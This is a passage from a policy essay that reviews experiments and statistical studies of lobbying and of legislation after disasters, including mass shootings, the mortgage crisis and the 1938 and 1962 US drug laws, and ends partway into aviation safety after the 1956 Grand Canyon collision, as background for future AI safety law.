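Professional lobbyists may do better outside the office. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. It asked to meet those in one group at their Capitol offices and those in another at a local restaurant, and left the third group alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or staffer to support a state policy and to say so on social media. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, in Good Authority, reports that support for the policy was over 25 points higher among legislators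 lobbied socially than in either of the other groups, which suggests that the office meetings achieved very little.

Camp and colleagues report a 12-point effect from the same experiment, and neither account explains the difference. One figure may count every legislator the firm invited and the other only those who came. Even 12 points is far more than the emails in the Northern state could have achieved, since support on Twitter there did not exceed 3.4 percent in any group. One of the California researchers, Lopez, is also a partner at K Street Consulting, so she may not be impartial about whether lobbying works. The restaurant meetings produced social media posts, mostly from legislators who already leaned towards the group's position.

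### Longer contact and later decisions

*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 experiment with 96 congressional offices. It tested a programme that came closer to building a relationship than a single email or dinner does. Programme staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, found researchers with that expertise and arranged meetings. The researchers could then answer questions, write briefs or comment on draft bills, but they did not lobby. Control offices received only publicly available research material.

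Over the next six months, 23.3 percent more of the offices in the programme introduced bills that referred to research evidence. The main article gives no margin of error for this figure. Staff in those offices also rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but did not differ on two other measures of how they valued it.

This is the only one of these experiments to look at what bills contained, but its coders counted features such as references to studies, statistical results and calls for new research. A bill could meet those criteria without including anything a researcher had recommended. The programme also had no effect on whether an office introduced a child and family bill.

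The best evidence that a briefing can have a lasting effect comes from Brazilian local government. According to Hjort's registry entry for the trial (2019), researchers randomly selected 881 mayors from 1,818 municipalities and invited them to an hour-long session on studies in which tax reminder letters had raised compliance. The researchers interviewed mayors and tax officials again 15 to 24 months later. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that informing mayors made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Columbia Business School describes the effect as a 33 percent increase among officials who attended. The two figures are consistent if about 30 percent of the municipalities would have sent the letters anyway.

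That delay of a year or more is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials long before they have a reason to act. But the policy was easy to adopt because it was simple, brought in money and probably had few organised opponents. A mayor also has far more control over a city's tax letters than a legislator has over a national law.

Only one of these experiments took place during a disaster. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed research summaries to randomly chosen state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 3,000 legislators and their staff got up to 75 emails each over roughly a year, and about 1,000 legislators got none. Those who received the emails published 24 percent more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19 (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 48 percent). The absolute change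 was small, from an average of 1.36 posts per legislator to 1.59. The emails also began when the pandemic did, so the trial tested contact during a crisis and provides little evidence about contact before one. The researchers didn't measure votes or laws.

### Why the results differ, and what nobody has tested

Some of the variation comes from how much time or political risk each request involves. A meeting takes half an hour of somebody's time, and cosponsoring a popular veterans' bill carries little political risk, but a vote on a partisan issue can lose a legislator the next election. Most of the positive results concern small requests on subjects with little organised opposition. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on Obamacare, and a safety law after a disaster may be nearly as prominent. Time and risk can't be the whole explanation, however, because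 Bergan's volunteers apparently changed votes, while the lobbyists in the Northern state got hardly any legislators to post a tweet.

The null results concern only the effect of an extra briefing, report or email, and can't show what a lobbyist's relationship with a legislator is worth. All the lobbyists who worked with Camp and colleagues already had strong relationships in their legislatures. The experiments randomly assigned who got the extra item, but those relationships existed in both groups. If a legislator already trusts a lobbyist and knows what the lobbyist wants, another email may add nothing.

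The experiments also often leave out the most powerful legislators. Camp and colleagues had to exclude certain party leaders because the college's lobbyist needed to send them the report in any case. Their 2018 experiment also excluded legislators with key committee leadership posts. Party and committee leaders decide which text advances after a disaster, so the average effect on the remaining members could be close to zero even if lobbying had a large effect on the law.

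These experiments therefore only partly support the claim that groups who engage earlier get more of what they want. Contact can change whom officials meet and what they endorse in public, and in Brazil it changed what some of them did more than a year later. No experiment shows that a group that starts before a disaster does better than one that starts the day after, or that its wording is more likely to end up in the statute. None of these experiments concerned AI, and none randomised a briefing before a disaster and then measured the law that followed.

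Such a trial would be possible but probably too small to give a clear answer. Suppose an advocacy group gave a draft AI safety law to legislators in 25 randomly chosen states and not in the other 25, and a disaster then happened. Suppose also that 20 percent of states would pass a similar law within two years without the briefings, and 40 percent would with them. The expected result is ten laws in the briefed states and five in the others. Even if the briefings had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten, so a trial of all fifty states could easily fail to detect a doubling of the rate. Legislators also copy bills from neighbouring states, which would make the gap smaller still.

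## Statistical studies of legislation after disasters

Some disasters are unpredictable enough that researchers can fairly compare places that had one with places that did not, even without an experiment. Mass shootings in the United States are a good example, because nobody can forecast where the next one will happen and state legislatures write most of the country's gun law. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) used these shootings to test whether a disaster leads to new laws, and whether those laws tighten or loosen gun restrictions.

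### Gun laws after mass shootings

The study covers all 20,409 gun bills introduced in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. Luca and colleagues matched these with 169 shootings in which at least four people died, leaving out gang, drug and most family killings. Such shootings caused about 0.13 percent of US gun deaths.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state had 20 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 26 in the year after, while states without shootings went from 20 to 22. The other states' 10 percent rise suggests that the first state would have had 22 bills without the shooting, so the estimated effect is four extra bills, an increase of 18 percent. The real model makes this comparison for all states and years at once, and adjusts for each state's usual number of bills and whether its legislature met that year.

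The result depends on the assumptions that gun bills in the affected states would have followed the same trend as elsewhere without the shootings, and that nothing else caused both the shootings and the bills. The 2019 working paper by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin gives decent support for both. Of 32 economic, social and policy variables, only unemployment predicted shootings, and it was associated with fewer gun bills, so it would tend to hide an effect. The researchers also ran 1,000 trials with randomly generated fictional shootings. Fewer than 1% of these trials gave a result for bills as strong as the real one.

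The method can't detect a national reaction, because it subtracts changes common to every state. In slides on the study, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra give the example of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook, a Connecticut school where a gunman killed 26 people. If legislators in Ohio introduced bills because of the shooting, the method counts those bills as part of the background. The total effect of shootings may therefore be larger than the estimate.

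In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 more in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. Legislators also introduced more bills after shootings that got more television coverage, but the deadliest shootings get the most coverage, so it's hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the death toll.

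To determine whether the new laws tightened or loosened gun rules, Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries without knowing the purpose of the study. Two readers judged each law, and they agreed on its category only 52 percent of the time. The analysis of direction uses the 37 percent of laws that both readers said tightened the rules or both said loosened them. The table converts the 2019 paper's coefficients into percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

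| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +49% (+16 to +93) | +11% (−5 to +30) |
| All gun laws passed | +33% (+9 to +61) | +8% (−13 to +33) |
| Laws loosening gun rules | +123% (+34 to +270) | −22% (−63 to +68) |
| Laws tightening gun rules | 0% (−37 to +59) | +1% (−24 to +33) |

All the clear effects are in Republican legislatures, where the clear change in direction is towards looser rules. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, since a one-third rise in tightening laws under Democrats would still fit the data. After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, legislatures under both parties passed more tightening laws. This exception matters for anyone preparing for a very large disaster, but it rests on only 11 cases, each a single state in a single year.

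Luca and colleagues' estimate of the loosening effect changed between versions of their paper. The 2016 draft put it at 75 percent. The 2019 text gives 115 percent, slightly below what the coefficient in the table implies, and the abstracts of the 2019 and 2020 versions call it a doubling. The 2019 paper doesn't explain the revision, but the researchers had evidently changed the data or the model, because other results changed too. In the first version, a mass-shooting death had 66 times the effect of an ordinary gun murder on the number of bills, as Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings* reported. That figure later became 80 and then 125. The 75 percent estimate is well inside the interval around the later one, so the two don't really conflict. An average state passed only about one clearly loosening law every four years, so doubling that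 rate means roughly one extra law for every four shootings.

Republicans who loosened gun laws often argued that armed bystanders stop shooters. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry guns. This looks like a ready-made proposal, but Luca and colleagues didn't check how many of the new laws reused older text, so their study can't test whether prepared drafts are more likely to pass.

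The pattern may have changed since 2014. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* counts 42 state laws that tightened gun rules in 2020 and 14 that loosened them. It credits better organised gun-control groups, and Poliquin expects them to be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever guns are in the news. But one of these groups, Everytown for Gun Safety, spent more than $15 million on state races and helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia, which then passed background checks. Everytown's success there may have come more from changing who held the seats than from having proposals ready.

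### Whether legislators change their votes

A legislature can pass different laws after a disaster even if none of its members change their minds, because the majority may bring up bills that it already favoured. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings*, used individual votes to test whether legislators change their minds. They combined voting records with ratings by the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, of whether each of some 15,000 state bills would strengthen or weaken gun control. This gave 14,585 legislators a yearly score on gun policy.

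They then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one. Across 53 shootings, the average change was close to zero. The 95 percent confidence interval rules out shifts larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. The result was similar for both parties, for school shootings, and for the deadlier attacks.

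Individual cases can give the misleading impression that a shooting changed a legislator's position. John McKinney, a Republican state senator whose district included Sandy Hook, helped pass a strict gun law after the shooting there. His score moved sharply towards gun control, from 0.40 in 2011 to −0.97 in 2012 and −1.00 in 2013. But nearly all of that shift was in the 2012 score, and the year was almost over when the shooting took place on 14 December. Chen and Kappelman also found that shifts of this size were as common among legislators without a shooting in their district as among those with one.

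In interviews, legislators described strong pressure to keep to the party line. One California Republican claimed that party leaders had threatened consequences for speaking about gun control, putting the cost of defending the seat at a million dollars per tweet. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this. Their design, like that of Luca and colleagues, would miss the effect of a shooting that moved legislators everywhere by the same amount.

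If a disaster doesn't change how legislators vote, writing the draft and controlling the agenda still matter, but mainly to people whose proposals could already have won a vote. In the worked example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, the advocate gained from the disaster only because the median legislator came to want a stricter law. Without that shift, nothing stricter than 30 could have passed, however well the advocate had prepared.

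### Congress after five environmental disasters

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) ran a similar test on the US House of Representatives, using 380 votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had scored as important. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of five disasters and concerned the same kind of hazard: Love Canal, Bhopal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn compared each member's votes on these fifteen with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

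On average, members were 5.4 percentage points *less* likely to take the environmental side on votes that followed a disaster. Kahn attributes this to the bills becoming more ambitious. Sponsors of the post-disaster bills had voted for the environmental position 73 percent of the time over their careers, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. In the years for which Kahn knew the sponsors, the gap was 3.3 points, and it fell to a statistically insignificant 0.7 when he controlled for their voting records. Environmentalists apparently responded to disasters by proposing stronger bills, and some colleagues who would have supported a milder bill voted no.

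The averages combine very different results for individual disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to take the environmental side after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. Kahn also compared the votes of members who had voted on nuclear companies' liability both in 1975, before either nuclear accident, and in 1987, after both. Twenty-five switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and five switched the other way.

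The Exxon Valdez votes also came out negative, even though the House passed its oil-spill bill by 375 to 5. This is probably because the League's scorecard usually leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees. Kahn's data therefore include the disputed amendments but leave out the consensus the disaster had produced, which makes them better evidence about how strict a law can get than about whether Congress will pass one.

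Congressional attention rose after the disasters, then faded. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in hearings during the Congress sitting at the time of the accident, and three times during the Congress of 1987–88. The members most likely to shift towards the environmental side were north-eastern liberals who took little corporate money. Kahn estimates that a member with no corporate contributions was 5.7 points more likely to take that side after a disaster, and that each extra 10 percentage points in the corporate share of contributions lowered the likelihood by 7.5 points. Companies may give to members who already agree with them, so this doesn't show that the contributions changed any votes.

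### Votes and money in the mortgage crisis

Members of Congress responded to harm in their own districts in 2008. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, studied two House votes from that year, one on help for homeowners who couldn't pay their mortgages and the other on the bank rescue. Every Democrat voted the same way on the homeowners' bill, so the comparison is among Republicans. In the paper's 2009 version, a one-standard-deviation rise in a district's mortgage default rate made its Republican member 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the homeowners' bill.

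Ideology does not easily explain this result. The increase in mortgage defaults since 2005 predicted votes, but the level in 2005 did not. Defaults on credit cards and car loans, for which the bill offered no help, made no difference. Members in close races responded more strongly to mortgage defaults. Perhaps mortgage defaults changed votes and shootings didn't because the bill offered money to particular voters, and a member could support it without taking the other party's side in a long-running dispute.

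The vote on the bank rescue bears more directly on the claim that groups who engage early get more. Members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the rescue, even after Mian and colleagues controlled for ideology, seats on the finance committee and the number of constituents working in finance. Donors often give to politicians who would support them anyway, so the researchers also looked at members who were about to retire and no longer needed contributions. For those members, past donations did not predict the vote. This is a good test, though retiring members may differ from the rest in other ways. More conservative members responded less to both defaults and donations.

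The financial industry may have given that money for reasons other than preparing for a crisis. *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) found that from 2002 the mortgage industry increasingly directed contributions to members of Congress whose districts had many subprime borrowers (people with weak credit). The industry wanted things from Congress during the boom, and its relationships with members remained when the boom ended.

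In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) found that lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage issues took more risks before the financial crisis, did worse in 2008 and were more likely to be rescued. Lenders in deeper trouble also needed rescuing more, so the higher rescue rate is only weak evidence that lobbying helped them get rescued.

### The advantage of the law already in force

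Most lobbying happens without a disaster. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that about 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, partly because well-funded groups and officials were often on both sides. A bill has to get through every stage to become law, so defenders of the existing law need to stop it at only one. A company that is content with current law can therefore do well in ordinary years without drafting a bill, and it needs its own draft mainly if a disaster makes some new law unavoidable.

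Studies of votes also miss what lobbyists achieve after a bill passes. *Ex Post Lobbying* (You 2017) showed that interest groups keep lobbying over bills that Congress has already passed. If a company lost the vote after a disaster but won back some of what it wanted during rulemaking, none of the voting studies would record it.

### From guns and banks to AI

These studies suggest that disasters increase legislative activity more reliably than they determine its direction, and that whoever already holds power tends to set that direction. The second pattern may depend on how partisan the subject is, and guns are an extreme case. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, found that mass shootings raised support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, except for school shootings, which raised it in both parties.

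AI divides the parties less clearly than guns do, as the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 suggests. The environmental votes Kahn studied may be a closer comparison, because Democrats and Republicans responded similarly to those disasters, apart from Bhopal. If many legislators have no settled view on AI, a disaster could change more votes than a shooting does, and earlier briefings might have more influence. Companies would benefit from this as much as their critics. So far, this is a guess based on other subjects.

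The effect of AI disasters on legislation will be difficult to test statistically. Luca and colleagues studied 169 shootings and, in every year, could compare states that had one with many that did not. An AI failure that shut down hospitals across the country would leave no unaffected states for comparison.

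## Medicines: the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Congress rewrote American drug law in 1938 and 1962, each time soon after a medicine had caused a disaster and with a bill already pending. Participants in both fights left detailed accounts, which help separate much of what people had prepared from what was added because of the disaster. In 1938 the disaster led Congress to add the most important part of the law. In 1962 it revived a bill that had already lost its main purpose, which was to make drugs cheaper.

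### Five years of bargaining over a 1933 bill

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated products and false labels but did not ban dangerous drugs. A false claim to cure a disease was illegal only if the government could prove fraud, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could legally claim that it worked. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed. A diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die, but its producer was acquitted.

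In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what was wrong with the Act and got President Roosevelt's permission to replace it. FDA officials supplied most of the ideas for the new bill. Cavers, a law professor who helped them draft it, calls himself "a biased judge" of the result. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

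The bill covered cosmetics and medical devices for the first time, and banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed. It gave the FDA control of advertising and let the secretary of agriculture set official quality grades for foods and binding limits on poisonous residues. The drafters had met drug and food companies that April but had no text to show them. Cavers came to think it would have been better to finish the draft and show it to companies and consumer groups before introducing it, because the secrecy created suspicion that never went away.

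Drug makers complained that the bill threatened Americans' right to "self-medication". Magazine publishers feared that official grades would make brand advertising less valuable. Apple growers, who used sprays containing lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the limits on residues. Few of these opponents expected to stop the bill, and Cavers thinks they were afraid to try, since consumers might conclude that the industries couldn't survive regulation. They tried to narrow it instead. Trade associations' lawyers wrote rival bills for friendly members of Congress to introduce, so by 1935 both sides had proposals ready.

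Copeland gave way to his opponents one at a time. In 1934 he dropped the multiple food grades, and a committee of the National Publishers Association then said it was satisfied with the sections it felt competent to judge. The concessions lost him support among liberal groups, many of which accepted the view of Consumers Research, a militant organisation, that the bill was now worthless. National women's organisations were also disappointed, but they lobbied harder.

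Drug makers pushed hardest to limit seizures. The FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend it in many courts. In 1935 senators from North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, and Missouri, home of the maker of Listerine, led a fight to allow only one seizure in most cases of false labelling. They won the vote 44 to 29.

The FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were also on opposite sides. The law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence Congress on a pending bill, so the FDA assembled an exhibition of harmful and useless products that it could not remove from sale. A columnist called the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors", and the industries' attacks publicized it. The FTC, which already policed advertising, lobbied members of Congress directly to keep that power. In June 1936 the House sided with the FTC by 190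 votes to 70, and the bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

Hardly anyone outside the affected trades was following the bill. Cavers found that the New York Times had put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Culpepper expects business to do best when the public pays this little attention. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House did nothing with it for the rest of the year.

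### What the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths added

Doctors had been using sulfanilamide safely, as a tablet or powder, against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but didn't test whether it was toxic, and the law didn't require it to (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The first shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide went out in early September. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105, and many were children with sore throats.

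The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol, so the label was false. According to Ballentine, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it if Massengill had called it a "solution". Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

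Officials who had wanted a new law for four years described the deaths as a failure of the old one. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained that the agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He also listed deaths and blindness from other new drugs, which made the elixir look like one case of a general problem. An official report, which included a letter from a bereaved mother, presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

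AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes other explanations for the deaths. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility, and pharmacy magazines mostly blamed doctors or manufacturers. If Congress had accepted one of these explanations, it might have left the deaths to the courts.

During a brief session that autumn, Copeland introduced a short, separate bill on new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a fuller one. Chapman's text went into the main bill with minor changes. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the government its safety test results, a list of the drug's ingredients, a description of how it was made and the proposed label. The company could start selling after 60 days unless the government objected or asked for more time.

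None of the earlier versions of the bill had contained this review. The drafters of 1933 had worked within the old system, in which the FDA acted only after a product was on sale, and Cavers was sure that nothing more ambitious could have passed. *Part II*, a history on the FDA's website, lists the changes the agency wanted when Roosevelt took office, and review before sale isn't among them. Cavers concedes that the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because the FDA would have had better grounds for seizing the elixir, but only once it was on sale. The Senate passed Copeland's version without debate in May 1938.

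Bargaining over the rest of the bill continued much as before. In March 1938, five months after the FDA learned of the deaths, Congress passed a separate bill that left the regulation of advertising with the FTC. The apple growers then persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any one of more than eighty district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, replied that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing the bill with that clause. The House passed the clause anyway, but negotiators from the two chambers weakened it. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

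*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls it "commonplace" now for scholars to say that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. This account relies on public outrage, and it fits the 1938 Act poorly because so few people were following the bill. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Capture theory also fits poorly, since the main addition was a burden that drug makers had not requested. Officials and women's groups who were already working on a bill seem to have mattered more than general anger. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, so the deaths probably changed its timing and content more than its chances of passing.

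### Kefauver's bill on drug prices

In late 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. He believed that patents and heavy advertising let companies overcharge. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes the evidence about Orinase, a diabetes tablet that cost Upjohn one cent to make and sold to patients for 14 cents. Upjohn's president testified that the company had set the price "on the basis of competition", meaning mainly insulin.

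After 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961. It would have given a company three years of exclusive sales, then required it to license its drug to competitors for a fixed fee of 8 percent. The bill also required companies to prove that new drugs worked, gave the FDA power over advertising claims and called for simple generic names.

Manufacturers, pharmacists and the pharmacy press united against the bill (Higby 2017). The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association led a publicity campaign that called prescriptions "America's biggest healthcare bargain". The American Medical Association, whose journal depended on drug advertising, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. The New England Journal of Medicine supported most of the bill but asked why drugs should have different patent rules from other products.

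The best account of what happened next comes from Wilbur Cohen, who handled legislation for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In *Wilbur J. Cohen* (National Library of Medicine, 1974), an interview recorded eleven years after the events, he recalled that in 1961 drug patents were "problem number 37" for a department busy with Medicare and schools. By the spring of 1962, Kefauver's subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. President Kennedy asked Cohen to work out a compromise on patents with Kefauver. Cohen answered that a compromise wouldn't gain any votes, because the votes they still needed were those of conservatives on the committee.

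Cohen therefore negotiated with a lawyer for the committee's Republicans and with Lloyd Cutler, who represented the drug companies. The committee's chairman, James Eastland, had promised to support whatever they agreed on. Nobody from Kefauver's side took part because Cohen assumed they would refuse to compromise. He preferred to deal with Cutler directly because the senators would have consulted the companies anyway.

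The talks produced twelve amendments, which Senator Everett Dirksen offered in June. Kefauver had not heard of them and denounced a "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Cohen's boss then told a House committee that the administration didn't support them. When a historian of the law later interviewed Cohen, he could no longer remember what the twelve amendments were, so his account is better evidence of who took part in the talks than of what they conceded. The historian said that the amendments had "sort of gutted the bill", and Cohen didn't disagree.

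### Thalidomide and the law of October 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries recommended for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. It never went on sale in the United States at the time, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the 1938 Act to keep asking for better evidence that it was safe. But the company that wanted to sell it had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. Seventeen of the women who took the drug while pregnant later reported having babies with deformities.

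A German paediatrician announced his suspicions about thalidomide in November 1961, and many countries had banned the drug by March 1962. In July, Senator Kefauver alerted the American press to revive his stalled bill, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The public and policymakers are supposed to learn of a focusing event at about the same time. Thalidomide is an odd example because Kefauver helped choose when the public would hear about it.

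On 1 August Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments that strengthened the bill. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), the agency drafted the new provisions specifically to prevent a disaster like thalidomide. Cohen remembered the seven amendments as leftovers from the earlier negotiations, and he didn't think most of them were very important. The two accounts may refer to different clauses. Both chambers passed the final bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962.

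The 1962 law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works, but that requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey objected that nobody had shown it to be safe. Higby and Wilkening both list the efficacy rule among the contents of the 1961 bill, although Higby also writes in the same article that Congress added it after the disaster. The proposal predated the disaster but passed because of it, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. Cohen said that his department and the companies had never really fought over the rule, although the doctors' association had.

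Other parts of the law did address the danger. Companies now had to give the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people. They also had to record who received the drug and report serious side effects. Patients in trials had to give informed consent. The FDA had to approve a drug before sale, whereas under the 1938 Act a company could begin selling if the agency missed its deadline.

Cohen also used the occasion to pursue a reform of his own. He had read the history of the 1938 Act to find out which reform would have done the most good if Congress had passed it then, and he settled on standards for how companies make drugs. These standards replaced Kefauver's plan to license manufacturers, and the industry didn't object to them.

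### What happened to each provision

The table follows the most disputed provisions of the two laws, along with some that passed more easily.

| Law | Provision | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Coverage of cosmetics and devices | 1933 bill | Passed |
| 1938 | Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as labelled | 1933 bill | Passed |
| 1938 | Several official quality grades for each food | 1933 bill | Dropped in 1934 after publishers objected |
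| 1938 | FDA control of advertising | 1933 bill | Lost to the FTC in March 1938 |
| 1938 | Limits on seizing a product in several places | Drug makers, by 1935 | Passed in a weak form |
| 1938 | Wider court review of regulations | Apple growers, by 1935 | Passed in a weaker form |
| 1938 | Review of new drugs before sale | Bills written after the deaths | Passed |
| 1962 | Compulsory licensing of patents | Kefauver's 1961 bill | Removed before the thalidomide news |
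| 1962 | Proof that drugs work | Kefauver's 1961 bill | Passed |
| 1962 | FDA control of prescription drug advertising | Kefauver's 1961 bill | Passed |
| 1962 | Licensing of manufacturers | Kefauver's 1961 bill | Replaced by manufacturing standards |

Most of these provisions existed before the disaster, which supports the claim that laws passed afterwards are mostly old text. But the provisions differed greatly in importance. Review before sale, which was added after the deaths, turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones, and it kept thalidomide off the American market 24 years later. Its sponsors were able to write it within months partly because the rest of the bill, including its definitions and penalties, already existed and needed only one more section.

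It is harder to judge from these cases whether early engagement helps, because all the main participants started early, leaving no group that began only after the disaster to compare them with. FDA officials got much of what they had proposed in their 1933 draft. Publishers, apple growers and the FTC each got something removed from the bill or added to it. Kefauver began more than two years before the thalidomide news but lost the provisions he cared about most. The winners were usually the groups with more votes on the relevant committee.

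Cavers does suggest that an early start helped the reformers in one way. The 1933 bill horrified the industries, but over five years they learned to tolerate much of it. He argues that if the drafters had begun with the text that eventually passed, opponents would have weakened that as well. He admits one could also argue that a milder first draft might have led to a stronger law.

### How much the drug industry lost

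The industry lost both times, judging by what companies had to do afterwards. After 1938, they had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. After 1962, they also had to run controlled studies to show that it worked, and the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved since 1938. According to Wilkening, that review removed most fixed-dose combinations of antibiotics from the market. Critics such as Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, blame the FDA's response for keeping useful drugs from patients, a result the drugs' makers would not have wanted either.

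Companies did much better at protecting what mattered most to them. In 1938 the FTC kept control of advertising, and it usually did no more than order an advertiser to stop. Soon afterwards, Hoge wrote in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that a large part of industry had seen the law's "practical worth". Hoge was counsel for the makers of proprietary medicines and had drafted one of the rival bills, so he may simply have been making peace with his clients' regulator. In 1962 the companies kept their patents and their freedom to set prices. Kefauver's hearings had found profit margins of at least 58.6 percent, and competition after three years would have threatened those margins far more directly than a requirement to test drugs.

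Industry seems more likely to have lost than won in 1938, because review before sale was such a large change. The evidence suggests that in 1962 it kept what it valued most. Senators had removed the patent provisions before the public was paying attention, and the final law did not restore them even though the disaster had put the companies on the defensive. Lobbying may not fully explain this outcome. Even the New England Journal had doubts about the patent plan, and thalidomide gave Congress a reason to want safer drugs but not cheaper ones. In 1984 Congress moved further from Kefauver's goal by extending patents to make up for the time companies spent getting new drugs approved.

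## Aviation and nuclear power: accidents, inquiries and industry proposals

In 1938 and 1962, Congress already had a drug bill pending when the disaster came. After air crashes and reactor accidents, lawmakers and regulators have relied more on official inquiries, a few of which began before the accident. Companies have tried to influence the outcome by briefing the people who write the reports and laws, and sometimes by proposing their own plan before the regulator chose one.

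### The Grand Canyon collision and the Act of 1958

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The pilots were flying under visual flight rules, under which they had to see and avoid other aircraft themselves. The United States had 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's official chronology (2022). Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to expand the system that controlled it.

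Several bodies shared responsibility for that system. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, the Civil Aeronautics Administration directed civil traffic, and the armed services ran their own large aviation systems. A committee tried to coordinate them. Pete Quesada, a retired general who sat on it, called it "the most unsuccessful, abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest you would possibly imagine".

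The White House had started work on the problem well before the collision. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* traces the work to January 1955, when Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired a presidential committee on government organisation, complained in a letter to his brother Laurence, the major stockholder in Eastern Airlines, that nobody had taken a good look at the country's future air transport problems. A group led by an investment banker then recommended a larger study, and in February 1956 Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general. Curtis had been working for more than four months when the airliners collided. A House subcommittee had opened hearings on the federal role in aviation five days before the collision.

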